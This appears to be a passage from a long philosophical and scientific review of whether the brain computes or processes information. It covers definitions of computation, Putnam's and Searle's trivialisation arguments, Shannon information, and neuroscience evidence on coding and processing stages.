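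Maley holds that a system computes if it manipulates representations through a mechanism that responds only to the property that does the representing. If the voltages in a circuit represent the number 86, changing them can be a step in a computation. Warming the circuit or painting it red is not, because its temperature and colour don't represent anything.

Piccinini, who classed the brain's computing as neither digital nor analog, defines computing by what a system is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, he holds that a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process its states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of. A rock doesn't compute because it has no function, and a stomach doesn't because digestion requires particular chemicals. Because computing is a function, a system can also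 fail at it. If a faulty calculator shows 13 for 4 × 3, Piccinini can say that it has made a mistake, whereas someone who considers only causes and effects has to say that it has correctly computed some other function.

Maley and Piccinini disagree about whether computing requires representation. In *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, Piccinini argues that it does not. Computer science students learn about simple machines that check whether a row of a's is followed by equally many b's, and the letters stand for nothing. Maley replies that almost every mechanism with separate states, including a light switch or a deadbolt, implements some abstract machine of this kind, and people do not call those computers.

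The table applies each definition to the same seven cases.

| Case | Richards and Lillicrap | Brette | Maley | Piccinini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Slide rule | no | no | yes | yes |
| Single logic gate | no | no | if its signals stand for something | yes |
| Thrown ball | no | no | no | no |
| Pile of transistors | depends on "in theory" | no | no | no |
| Person with pencil and paper | yes | yes | if the marks stand for something | yes |
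| Brain | yes | no | yes | yes |

A slide rule needs somebody to move it, so strictly the person and the slide rule compute together. Nicholas Denyer, commenting on Piccinini's post, suggested that a system performs a computation if we can use it to perform that computation. That could change the conclusion about the ball, which would then compute its landing distance for anyone who threw it to find out.

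Some of the disagreement arises because Richards, Lillicrap and Brette define "computer", while Maley and Piccinini mainly define "computing". The input-output version is only the claim that the brain computes, so Brette's conclusion that the brain is not a computer does not refute it.

### Can a brain compute everything that is computable?

Richards and Lillicrap's argument that the brain is literally a computer runs roughly as follows:

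1. A computer is physical machinery that can, in theory, compute any computable function.
2. The brain is physical machinery.
3. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program. Without paper, the person has less memory but the same abilities.
4. Artificial neural networks can compute any computable function, and real nerve circuits can do at least as much.
5. So the brain is a computer.

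They add that other people use "computer" to mean a human-made machine that works through its instructions one at a time. Brains are clearly not like that. They conclude that the debate is about the meaning of a word, and that scientists should state which definition they are using.

The first step would exclude Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, which could do only one job but is still classed by engineers as an analog computer. Maley objects that only some kinds of computing are universal.

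The third step is true of people who can read instructions. But cats can't follow instructions, so the argument would show that a human brain is a computer but leave open whether a cat's brain is one. It also rests on one skill that people learn at school, and studying that skill can't show us how a person or a cat hears where a sound comes from.

For the fourth step, Richards and Lillicrap cite two theorems. Hornik (1991) proved that a network with a layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function (roughly, one whose graph has no jumps) as closely as you like over a limited range of inputs, if it has enough hidden units. The idea is easiest to see with units that switch on sharply. Ten such units can approximate the square of a number between 0 and 1 if they switch on at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, each adding a fixed amount to the output. The output then rises in steps,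 and with the right step heights the error never exceeds 0.1. With 100 units, it never exceeds 0.01.

So for each function, some network comes close, but a different function needs different weights. This is weaker than universality. In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials, such as 3x² − x + 2, can also approximate any continuous function over a limited range, but that doesn't make a polynomial a computer.

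Siegelmann and Sontag proved the stronger result that a single network of 886 units with feedback connections is universal, meaning it can imitate any Turing machine. Kilian (1993) explains that the network's weights stay the same whichever machine it imitates. Only the starting activity of the units changes, so that activity serves as the program.

The network can do this because a unit's activity can hold a whole tape as the digits of one number. In a simplified example, an activity of 0.1011 could stand for the symbols 1, 0, 1, 1. Multiplying by 10 gives 1.011, so the first symbol is 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.011 for the rest. A tape of 1,000 symbols then needs an activity accurate to 1,000 digits, which is far more precision than any nerve cell has. If each unit can take only a limited number of levels, the network also has a limited number of states, which makes it a finite automaton,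 a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Siegelmann (1996) traces the link between such automata and networks of on-off units back to McCulloch and Pitts.

A laptop is a finite automaton too. With 16 gigabytes of memory it has about 137 billion bits, so it could not compare the number of a's and b's in a long enough row. Strictly speaking, no finite machine is universal. Calling a laptop universal "in theory" ignores this limit, which is reasonable because its owner can add storage and the processor will go on working as before. A person who is calculating can add paper in the same way.

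Brette objects that the phrase "in theory" can cover much bigger changes, such as wiring up his pile of transistors. He argues that the pile would become a computer only if it included machinery that built the right circuit from a user's instructions.

Richards and Lillicrap can answer that they set aside only limits on memory, time and energy, and that assembling a pile goes further than that. With this answer they keep their definition but lose the fourth step. Hornik's theorem requires someone to choose new weights for each function, which is a kind of rewiring. Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem requires no rewiring, but it applies to a brain only if the brain contains a network like theirs, with impossibly accurate cells. Learning changes a brain's connections, but not into every possible pattern. The best remaining argument that the brain is universal is therefore the example of the person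 with pencil and paper.

Richards and Lillicrap are right that many critics have something like a laptop in mind, and that this causes needless quarrels. But choosing a definition does not end the debate. Under Maley's definition, for example, researchers still have to find out whether the brain's mechanisms work on representations.

### Putnam's rock

A theorist who says that the brain computes must also explain implementation, the relation between an abstract computation and the physical system that carries it out. On one simple account, a system implements a computation if its physical states match the computation's states in the right order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this account on a rock warming in the morning sun.

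Block's program multiplied 4 by 3 by adding 4 to an answer three times. It passes through four states, and so does the rock.

| Time | Temperature of the rock | Additions left | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 10° | 3 | 0 |
| 9:00 | 11° | 2 | 4 |
| 10:00 | 12° | 1 | 8 |
| 11:00 | 13° | 0 | 12 |

If matching is enough, the rock has multiplied 4 by 3. In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam generalised this kind of reasoning:

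1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because light and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting it.
2. So anyone can match its successive states, over any period, with the successive states of any finite automaton that takes no input. If the automaton returns to a state, that state simply corresponds to "either this physical state or that one".
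3. A system that goes through matching states in the right order, with each bringing about the next, implements the automaton.
4. A rock does this, so it implements every such automaton.

Automata that respond to inputs are harder to match, because a rock does not produce the right outputs in response to inputs. For these automata, Putnam concluded only that any system implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. This would still reduce functionalism to behaviourism, because two people who behaved alike would count as having the same inner organisation. *Computation, implementation, cognition* argues that if the result about rocks is true, your brain implements infinitely many different organisations at once, and a functionalist should conclude that you have infinitely many minds.

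### Searle's wall

Searle reached a similar conclusion without a proof. His example was WordStar, a word-processing program popular in the 1980s:

1. What makes something a digital computer is that someone can treat its states as 0s and 1s. Carburettors are different, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which is why nobody offers to make one out of pigeons.
2. The wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them has the same structure as WordStar.
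3. So the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running any program, including whatever program the brain might run.

Searle thought a tighter definition of computing could probably block this result, but he didn't think that would help. In his view, nothing is a symbol unless somebody treats it as one. We might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but they would be chairs only in relation to people who sat on them. Similarly, he argued, we could find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but it would be a computation only in relation to someone who interpreted it as one. We could equally describe a nail as computing how far to go into the wood when a hammer hits it.

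### Chalmers's reply

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only what happened to the rock that morning. A real implementation must also behave correctly in situations that did not arise. In the multiplication program, "2 left, answer 4" always leads to "1 left, answer 8". If the rock had been at 11° in the evening, it would have cooled to 10°, so the program would have gone backwards. The program can also multiply 5 by 2, and the table lists no rock states for that calculation.

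Chalmers then showed that a rock could get round this if it contained a clock, meaning any part that goes reliably through a series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone sets it. With the dial at one position, the ticks of the clock could correspond to the steps of 4 × 3, and with the dial at another, to the steps of 5 × 2. Such a rock would implement every finite automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concluded that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because their starting state determines everything they do, as with a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have acted differently in other circumstances.

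Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but he found a loophole there as well. One device might answer 0 to every number, while another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. If the simple device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it has a different state for every possible history. Someone can then match those states with the steps of the prime test, so the simple device counts as testing for primes under the definition so far.

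Chalmers's solution was to require that each part of the computation's state correspond to its own region of the physical system, and that the parts affect one another as the computation specifies, whatever values they have. In the multiplication program, the number of additions left and the answer are separate parts. If someone changed the answer from 4 to 9 when two additions were left, the program would add 4 twice and finish at 17. The rock's temperature stands for both numbers, so nobody can change one without changing the other.

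An impostor can still meet this requirement if each of its parts records the whole previous state. But an impostor with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times bigger after 100 steps, and no real system could grow that much. Chalmers admitted that such an impostor is still possible in principle, so his definition needs another condition. The definition may also be too strict, because a part of a computation need not stay in one region. Ordinary computers, for example, move data around in memory.

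The philosopher Jack Copeland made a simpler objection to Putnam's kind of matching. To draw up the table for the rock, we had to know in advance that the answer would be 12, so nobody could use the rock to find out what 4 × 7 is.

### What remains in dispute

According to Miłkowski, most philosophers who work on implementation now think Putnam and Searle were wrong to claim that objects such as rocks and walls can run programs under the right description. He also argues that if any object could run any program this way, nobody would need to buy a new computer, since they could redescribe the old one.

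Searle could accept this and still insist that a computation needs an observer, but Chalmers's conditions don't include one. Whether changing one voltage in a chip would alter another is a fact about the chip, just as it is a fact about a heart that squeezing it moves blood. But people do decide whether a chip's voltages stand for prices or temperatures. So Searle's point is strongest against definitions of computation that require representation, and the question for the brain is whether its states stand for anything without someone deciding that they do.

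A second dispute is over how many physical systems compute. Chalmers accepts that every physical system implements some automaton, if only one with a single state. He thinks this is harmless, because almost no system implements any given complex automaton. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, goes further and argues that being a computer is partly a matter of perspective. He looked for a condition that would include desktop computers and exclude stomachs, washing machines and planetary systems, and did not find one. He thinks representation fails as a condition because a stomach carries information about what its owner has eaten, while a chess program's states represent chess positions only because people interpret them that way.

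Piccinini and the engineer Neal Anderson proposed a stricter test in 2024. Suppose that on the rock 10° and 12° stand for 0, while 11° and 13° stand for 1, so that the rock goes through 0101. You can then tell from the exact temperature whether the rock is at the first 0 or the second. They argue that in a real implementation, you should be able to predict how the computation will go just as well from the 0 or 1 as from the exact physical state. A gate in a chip passes because it responds the same way to slightly different high voltages.

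Not everyone accepts that situations that never arise should matter to a mind. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argued that over a limited period any open system goes through the same series of states as a program does on a single run. Removing the instructions that the program does not use during that time would change nothing that happens in the machine, so it is odd to think that removing them could switch off a conscious experience. This is a good objection to the claim that implementing the right program is enough for consciousness. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the brain computes, since engineers judge whether a calculator works by what it would do with any numbers, not just the ones entered today.

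### How the moth could prove Maley wrong

Maley wants the claim that the brain computes to be refutable by evidence. His example is the moth that turns away from a distant bat and flies erratically when the bat is close. On his definition, the moth is computing if the neural firing rate represents how close the bat is and the circuits that control flight respond to that rate and not to something else.

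The first condition is probably met. The biologist Kenneth Roeder, whose work Maley draws on, played artificial bat-like pulses to moths in flight, and they took evasive action even though no bat was there. So the ear's signal can be wrong, unlike a puddle's depth.

The second condition is easier to doubt. Each ear of the moth has two of these cells, and one of them responds only to loud sounds. That cell may trigger the erratic flight whenever it fires, regardless of either cell's firing rate. If so, the moth might still compute, but not in the analog way Maley describes. The evidence so far is mixed. In 2009 John Ratcliffe and colleagues studied a tiger moth that clicks back at bats, and found that activity in the more sensitive cell was enough to start the clicking, but that the moths clicked more when both cells were active.

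If researchers found that the flight muscles responded to neither cell, and that sound triggered the manoeuvre directly by shaking some part of the wing, Maley would have to say that no computation was involved. He already holds that nerve cells do many things unrelated to computing, such as staying alive. His wording needs some care, since no mechanism is sensitive *only* to the representing property. A laptop's transistors, for example, are also affected by heat. He presumably means that other influences must not affect the result under normal conditions.

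### Safe claims and informative ones

The moth also shows what a theorist gains and loses by loosening the definition.

| Claim about the moth | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| Some algorithm would give the same responses to the same sounds. | Almost nothing |
| Its nervous system implements some automaton. | Nothing, since a rock implements a simple one |
| Its nervous system has the job of turning signals into steering by a rule that does not depend on what the signals are made of. | Steering that works only because of the particular chemistry of the signals |
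| The firing rate represents the bat's closeness, and the flight system responds to that rate. | A flight system that responds to something else |
| The moth's brain runs a stored program. | No store of instructions that the brain reads and carries out |

The first two claims are hard to refute because they rule out little. Chalmers and Miłkowski can make the second informative by naming a particular automaton, but that claim then needs evidence, like any other theory of how the moth works.

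The third claim, which follows Piccinini, is harder to classify. Eric Thomson, commenting on Piccinini (2015), *Does Computation Require Representation?*, worried that enzymes, or organisms that swim towards light, might count as computing too. Piccinini can exclude the enzyme because it acts on one kind of molecule and could not do its job with another. The light-seeking organism is harder to exclude, because the signal between its light sensor and whatever moves it could be electrical, chemical or even mechanical. By Piccinini's definition it may well compute. That might be correct, but it would mean that computing began long before brains evolved.

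The input-output version is appealing because it makes no commitment about what happens inside the brain, but the claims that could turn out false all make such a commitment. A defender therefore has to choose between saying that the brain computes functions by whatever internal means, which is almost certainly true but explains little, and making a narrower claim about those means.

Shagrir thinks neuroscientists have a good reason to view the brain as computing, even if that view is a perspective. They use it to explain tasks that they can describe only by saying what the signals are about. For example, to reach for a cup, a person has to get from the positions of the hand and the cup to a direction of movement. If the hand is 10 centimetres to the right of the body's midline and the cup is 30, the hand has to move 20 centimetres to the right. A circuit explains how the brain gets the movement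 right if its signals have the same relation, with one equal to the difference between the other two. Digestion doesn't need this kind of explanation, because we can describe all of it without saying what any of the stomach's states are about.

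## The brain as an information processor

Many neuroscientists who would hesitate to call the brain a computer still say that it processes information. In this version of the computer metaphor, the brain's main job is to take in information, transform it and use it. In the collection by Kelty-Stephen and colleagues, Cisek reports that many researchers think arguing about this is a waste of time. But "information" has several meanings, and the claim is almost empty on some of them and quite bold on others.

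### Counting in bits

The most exact meaning of "information" comes from Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who published a theory of communication in 1948. Shannon studied how to reproduce at one end of a line a message that someone had chosen at the other. For this purpose, what matters is which other messages the sender might have chosen, not what the message means.

Suppose a sender picks one of eight signals, all equally likely. A receiver could identify the signal with three yes-no questions. The first answer narrows the eight signals to four, the second to two, and the third to one. Each signal therefore carries 3 bits.

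When signals are not equally likely, a signal with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare signal carries more than a common one. The average, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), is the entropy of the source. If one of the eight signals occurs half the time and the other seven are equally likely, the entropy falls from 3 bits to about 2.4, because the receiver can often guess the signal correctly.

Real lines also garble signals. Mutual information measures how much the received signal reduces the receiver's uncertainty about which signal was sent. If a line is so bad that the receiver can tell only whether the signal was among the first four or the last four of the eight, the mutual information is 1 bit instead of 3. Neuroscientists apply the same measure to nerve cells, treating the stimulus as the signal sent and the cell's firing as the signal received.

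### Information and meaning

Piccinini and Scarantino (2010), in *Computation vs. information processing*, distinguish Shannon information from two kinds of information that are about something. Miłkowski uses a fourth, simpler notion, structural information. A fire alarm that rings one day in a hundred carries information in all four senses.

| Kind of information | What the alarm carries |
|---|---|
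| Structural: how many yes-no questions it takes to describe a thing's state | 1 bit, since the alarm either rings or is silent |
| Shannon: how unexpected the state is | 0.08 bits a day on average, because silence is nearly certain, but 6.6 bits on a day when it rings |
| Natural: what the state makes likely, through a physical connection | Ringing makes smoke in the building more likely |
| Non-natural: what the state stands for | "There is a fire", which may be false |

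Shannon's measure ignores meaning, so the string "2#r %h@" can carry more information than the word "avocado" if the receiver has less reason to expect it. Natural information depends on a physical connection. In *Information processing, computation, and cognition* (2010), Piccinini and Scarantino explain that spots carry natural information about measles if they make measles more likely, even if a particular patient with spots does not have it. Non-natural information is another name for representation.

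Any causal process, even the flow of a river, processes structural information. Natural information is nearly as common. The depth of a puddle, for example, carries natural information about the rain. Calling the brain an information processor therefore distinguishes it from other things only if this means that the brain uses representations or that its function is to handle information.

Piccinini and Scarantino argue that computing and processing information are different, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people equate them. A calculator multiplying 27 by 15 is computing, but it generates no Shannon information because the inputs already determine the answer. The part of a phone that turns a digital music file into a varying voltage for the loudspeaker processes Shannon information without computing digitally. It does compute in Piccinini and Scarantino's broadest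 sense, which includes analog and neural computing. In that sense, processing Shannon information is only one kind of computing.

### How psychologists used Shannon's theory

George Miller was among the first psychologists to use Shannon's measure. In a well-known 1956 article, he reviewed experiments in which people heard a tone and identified which one of a set it was. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they made more mistakes as the set grew. However large the set, their answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information about the tone, as if they could tell only six tones apart.

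Around the same time, William Hick and Ray Hyman found that people take longer to choose a response when there are more possibilities. Each extra bit of information adds about the same time, roughly 150 milliseconds in Hyman's experiment, so going from two possible signals to four slows people down about as much as going from four to eight.

Miller concluded that short-term memory is limited by the number of familiar units, which he called chunks, rather than by the number of bits. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits and a word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. If the limit were a fixed number of bits, a person who could repeat seven decimal digits should manage 23 binary digits but only two words. Miller reported that people can repeat about nine binary digits and five words. A colleague who had learned to group binary digits into larger units could repeat 40 binary digits.

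The British psychologist Donald Broadbent drew more on Shannon's picture of a communication channel than on his mathematics. In a 1954 experiment, he played three digits to one ear and, at the same time, three different digits to the other. Someone who heard 7, 3, 6 on the left and 2, 9, 4 on the right would usually report 736 and then 294, although 7 and 2 had arrived together. People got about 65 per cent of the lists right when they reported one ear at a time, but only about 20 per cent when they had to report the digits pair by pair. Broadbent proposed that a filter lets through signals from one ear at a time while the others wait briefly in a store. In his 1958 book *Perception and Communication*, he drew this as a flow chart running from the senses, through the filter and a channel of limited capacity, to the muscles.

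According to the review *Information Theory and Cognition*, Shannon warned that the core of his theory was a branch of mathematics, and the psychologist Lee Cronbach objected to applying it indiscriminately. The theory is difficult to apply in psychology because it describes a whole set of possible messages, while psychologists usually want to know what a person does with a particular one. In 1959, G. H. Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades also reported that after more than 40,000 responses, a person chose among four signals as quickly as between two. Practice had not changed the number of bits in each choice, so bits alone could not explain how long a choice takes. Psychologists gradually stopped measuring information in bits but continued to use flow charts.

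### Dividing behaviour into stages

Cisek thinks much of the metaphor's appeal comes from the flow charts, which let researchers divide up an enormous problem. It seems impossible to explain in one step how light from an apple leads to a hand closing round it. Researchers can instead suppose that perception builds an internal representation of the apple, that cognition uses this to decide whether to eat it, and that action turns the decision into commands to the muscles. They can then divide each stage again. Perception, for example, might first separate the apple from its background and then detect its features.

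A theory that divides processing into stages needs an intermediate representation, which is the output of one stage and the input of the next. If the theory is right, some activity in the brain should vary as that representation would, and experimenters can look for it.

Neuroscientists have found many candidates for brain activity that carries information the brain uses. In 1971 Ronald Dubner and Semir Zeki reported that cells in an area of the monkey's visual cortex, now known as MT, respond most strongly to movement in a particular direction. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and on some trials used an electrode to stimulate a group of MT cells that preferred one direction. The monkeys then reported that direction more often. The cells' activity varied with the movement, and the monkeys' decisions depended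 on that activity.

### When does a signal encode something?

Most findings that the brain encodes something show only that brain activity varies with something in the world. Cisek objects that this is bound to happen in any system that interacts with the world. Heart rate varies with running speed, but the heart's job is not to encode speed. He adds that an experimenter can usually "decode" a variable from brain activity only in unnatural conditions, and only by already knowing everything else that affects the activity.

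A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a person is running half the time and frightened half the time, independently, and that the heart races in either case. There is then 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the person is running, and knowing whether the heart is racing removes only about 0.31 bits of it. If an experimenter keeps the person calm, the heart races only when the person runs, so it removes the full bit. The experimenter could then report that a racing heart is a perfect code for running, but this would not hold outside the laboratory, where the person is sometimes frightened.

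*Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2019) gives three arguments against talk of neural codes. The first is that what a cell's firing corresponds to depends on details of the experiment that the firing doesn't convey. The second is that a code conveys information only to someone who already knows what its signals stand for. Brette illustrates this in *What is computational neuroscience?* with dots on a radar screen, which someone who had never seen anything but the dots would not take to represent submarines or whales. A neuroscientist can compare a monkey's brain activity with the dots on the screen the monkey is watching, but the monkey's brain has only the activity.

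Brette's third argument is that a spike count comes too late to cause other cells' responses. An experimenter might count a cell's spikes over the half-second after a picture appears. That count doesn't exist until the half-second is over, and by then other cells have already reacted to the first spikes.

Combining signals from many cells partly answers the third argument. If 100 cells each fire 40 times a second, a cell connected to all of them receives about 20 spikes in 5 milliseconds, which may be enough to respond to their rate without waiting. The second argument is harder to answer, but it doesn't follow that someone inside the brain must know the code. Newsome's group rewarded their monkeys for correct judgments, so a monkey could learn which actions led to a reward when certain cells were active, without comparing the cells with the world. Brette thinks perception has to build information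 from the relations between an animal's actions and the signals that follow. This counts against a fixed dictionary that translates spikes into things, but a defender of representation could accept it as an account of how neural signals come to stand for anything.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, which a journal published in 2026, propose four questions for anyone who claims that a neural response represents a feature of the world:

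- Sensitivity: how much of the uncertainty about the feature does the response remove?
- Specificity: how much of the variation in the response does the feature account for?
- Invariance: does the response stay the same when other features change?
- Functionality: do other processes in the brain use the response as information about the feature?

The racing heart does badly. Its sensitivity to running is 0.31 out of 1. Its specificity is 0.38, and it is not invariant, because fear also makes it race. It also fails on functionality, since as far as anyone knows the body does not use the heartbeat to work out how fast it is running. The MT cells do much better, and the electrode experiment is direct evidence of their functionality.

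The answers still depend on which features the experimenter thinks to vary. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones green, cells that respond to colour will seem to represent ripeness. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs some apples that are green when ripe. Better experiments of this kind answer Brette's first argument in principle, but no experimenter can vary every feature.

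Another difficulty for fixed codes comes from place cells, nerve cells in the brain's hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Over days, many of them stop responding to their old spot or start responding to a new one. In 2025 Jason Climer, Daniel Dombeck and colleagues used virtual reality to keep the sights and smells of a track the same from day to day, and the cells' responses still changed just as fast. A dictionary matching cells to places would soon be out of date. If these cells represent places, the rest of the brain must either keep adjusting to the changes or rely on some pattern across many cells that changes more slowly.

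In *Neural coding* (2019), a reply to 27 commentaries on his article, Brette calls the idea behind coding a "bureaucratic model of the brain". The phrase suggests offices that receive documents, process them and pass them on. In *Brains beyond computers* (2026), he extends his criticism to all theories of the brain that rest on engineering concepts, because a machine is made by someone for a purpose. These concepts include computation, code, information and control, which Cisek wants to use in place of the other three. But a concept's origin in engineering doesn't settle whether it applies to brains. The experiments on MT and place cells are better evidence, and they support different conclusions.

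### Signals that ignore the stages

If perception, cognition and action were separate stages, cells in the brain's action regions should respond last, and signs of a decision should appear mainly in between. Cisek cites much evidence against this. Cells in regions that control movement can respond to a visual stimulus within 50 milliseconds, well before the regions that recognise objects. Matthew Schmolesky and colleagues found in 1998 that, in anaesthetised monkeys, cells in the frontal eye fields, which help to direct the eyes, responded on average about 75 milliseconds after a flash. Cells in V4, on the route to object recognition, took about 104 milliseconds.

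The stages of seeing also don't come together as the theory suggests. One visual pathway mainly handles where things are and another mainly what they are, but researchers have found no place where the two combine into a single internal model of the scene. Decision-related signals appear in the frontal and parietal cortex and the basal ganglia, but also in the primary motor cortex and the superior colliculus, which are only a few connections from the muscles. Simon Musall and colleagues found in 2019 that movements, including fidgeting unrelated to the task, dominated activity across the whole upper surface of a mouse's brain.

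The largest test so far came in 2025 from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists. In 12 laboratories, 139 mice turned a small wheel to bring a striped patch to the centre of a screen while probes recorded from 621,733 cells in 279 brain areas. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. The patch was more likely to appear on one side than the other for long runs of trials, and a companion study found activity reflecting the mouse's expectation of the side in 20 to 30 per cent of the regions. These included some of the first regions to receive signals from the eye, where expectations would not appear if the brain worked in a strict sequence of stages.

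But in the same recordings, signals about the patch appeared first in the areas that neuroscientists already regarded as visual, and only later spread to regions whose activity built up towards a choice. Finding a signal in a region also doesn't show that the region does the corresponding job. In 2016 Leor Katz, Alexander Huk and colleagues temporarily silenced part of the parietal cortex in monkeys that were judging moving dots. Cells there carry strong decision signals, but the monkeys judged about as well as before. When the researchers silenced MT, the monkeys did much worse. So Cisek's first objection, that a signal can vary with something without encoding it, weakens his second, because some of the decision signals found all over the brain may be by-products.

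The evidence rules out separate parts of the brain that perceive, think and act one after another, but it doesn't rule out every division into steps, since steps can overlap in time and share cells. Cisek also objects more generally that psychologists invented concepts such as attention and working memory to explain human thought, so nobody should expect them to fit the brains of animals whose ancestors parted from ours millions of years before humans existed. A defender could reply that the stages describe only human thinking, as a kind of software acquired by learning. Cisek answers that the brains of people and monkeys show similar activity during similar tasks, which would be odd if the human arrangement came entirely from learning.

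Cisek accepts that brains process information, but he compares this to saying that cars process energy. That is also true of power stations and chloroplasts, and it doesn't explain why cars have windscreen wipers. A car is for transporting people, and he thinks a brain is for controlling behaviour. This is a good objection to the idea that the brain's main job is processing information, though a supporter of that idea who stresses that the brain *uses* information may hold a view close to Cisek's.

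### Neuroscience on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand the chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a unit that adds two numbers. If the methods cannot find these stages in the chip, their failure to find neat stages in the brain is weaker evidence that the brain has none.

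Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected, so that a computer could simulate every one. Jonas and Kording studied the chip as if it were a brain, treating three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

First they disabled one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to the brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games, because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that happened to matter for some games and not others. A careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* was specialized for that game.

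They also looked for transistors whose switching varied with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for cells that prefer a certain stimulus. Some had strong preferences, but none of these had anything directly to do with brightness. The average activity of whole regions of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves and were a side effect of the chip's work. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly identified some connections and missed others. Another method, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few patterns, correctly picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but it did not reveal how the chip works.

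Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they simulated only the start of each game, with nobody playing, that a chip repeating a single operation would have been easier to analyse, and that the brain is not a processor. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand than the brain, since the chip contains no randomness and has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of cell.

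The results cast doubt on the methods and weaken arguments on both sides of the dispute about the metaphor. A cell's preference for a stimulus is weak evidence that the cell represents it, since transistors can have misleading preferences too. But signals that seem scattered all over the brain don't show that it lacks organised steps of processing, since these methods missed the steps in a chip that has them.

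### Epstein's dollar bill

The psychologist Robert Epstein rejects the information-processing version of the computer metaphor. In his 2016 essay *The empty brain*, he writes that "your brain does not process information, retrieve knowledge or store memories." In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Brains Are Not Computers*, he says that computers literally process information because they encode it in patterns of ones and zeros. He says people never develop anything of the kind.

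Epstein's main evidence is a classroom demonstration in which he asked a student to draw a dollar bill on the board from memory, then to draw another while looking at a real one. The first drawing was a crude sketch and the second was much more detailed. He argued that if her brain had stored a representation of the bill, she could have copied from it. In his view, experience changes the brain in an orderly way that lets a person later sing a song or recognise a banknote without retrieving anything.

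Miłkowski replies that Epstein assumes a computer must store things in full detail. A JPEG file, the usual format for digital photographs, still stores a photograph even though it saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. Psychologists already knew that memory keeps only part of what people see. In 1979 Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams asked Americans to draw a penny, a coin people can use without remembering its details, and typically they put only three of its eight main features in the right place.

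The demonstration supports a modest version of the claim that Epstein rejects. The student's sketch resembled a dollar bill because she had seen bills before, so something in her had kept information about them, in Shannon's sense. Epstein can describe this as an orderly change in her brain, but a lasting change that depends on what a person has seen is what most researchers mean by a stored memory. His position is stronger if he means only that the brain has no filing system with addresses and exact copies. The lack of such a system counts against the rule-program version, but an information processor does not need one.

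Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) replied to Epstein that genomes and immune systems also seem to process information. This makes the claim about brains more plausible but less interesting, because it no longer sets brains apart. A year before Epstein's essay, Gary Marcus had made a bolder claim in a New York Times piece defending the comparison of brains to computers. He called the brain a machine for processing information in lawful, systematic ways, and said the idea would be useful only if it guided research.

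Marcus, with Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, suggested starting from a kind of chip called the field-programmable gate array. It consists of many small blocks that can all work at once, and an engineer can set each to do a different job, such as arithmetic or looking things up in a table. They proposed that the brain, though not literally such a chip, might likewise be made of basic operations, such as putting things in sequence, retrieving something from memory or routing signals from one region to another. Perception, thought and action would all use these operations, so Cisek's evidence against those three stages isn't evidence against the proposal. But Marcus offered the operations as a starting point, and researchers would still need better methods than those Jonas and Kording tried.

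### Picking up information

The most developed alternative to the information-processing version holds that animals use information without processing it. The psychologist James Gibson, who founded ecological psychology, held that light reaching a moving animal already contains the information the animal needs, so the animal only has to pick it up.

Suppose a ball is flying straight at your face at a steady speed. To find out when it will hit you, you might estimate its distance and speed and divide the distance by the speed. But the ball's image also grows as it approaches, and the width of the image divided by the rate at which it is growing gives the time directly. If the image is 2 degrees wide and growing by 1 degree a second, the ball will arrive in about two seconds, whatever its size, distance or speed. Ecological psychologists call this quantity tau.

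Miłkowski replies that picking up information is a way of processing it, because the information has to be present in the light and the animal has to change its state in response, which is enough for processing in his sense. He thinks Gibson's followers have in mind something more specific, a series of stages that each add information, as in Marr's theory of vision. His reply answers anyone who thinks that no processing takes place. But in his broad sense a river also processes information, so ecological psychologists can agree with him and still reject the intermediate representations that most neuroscientists look for.

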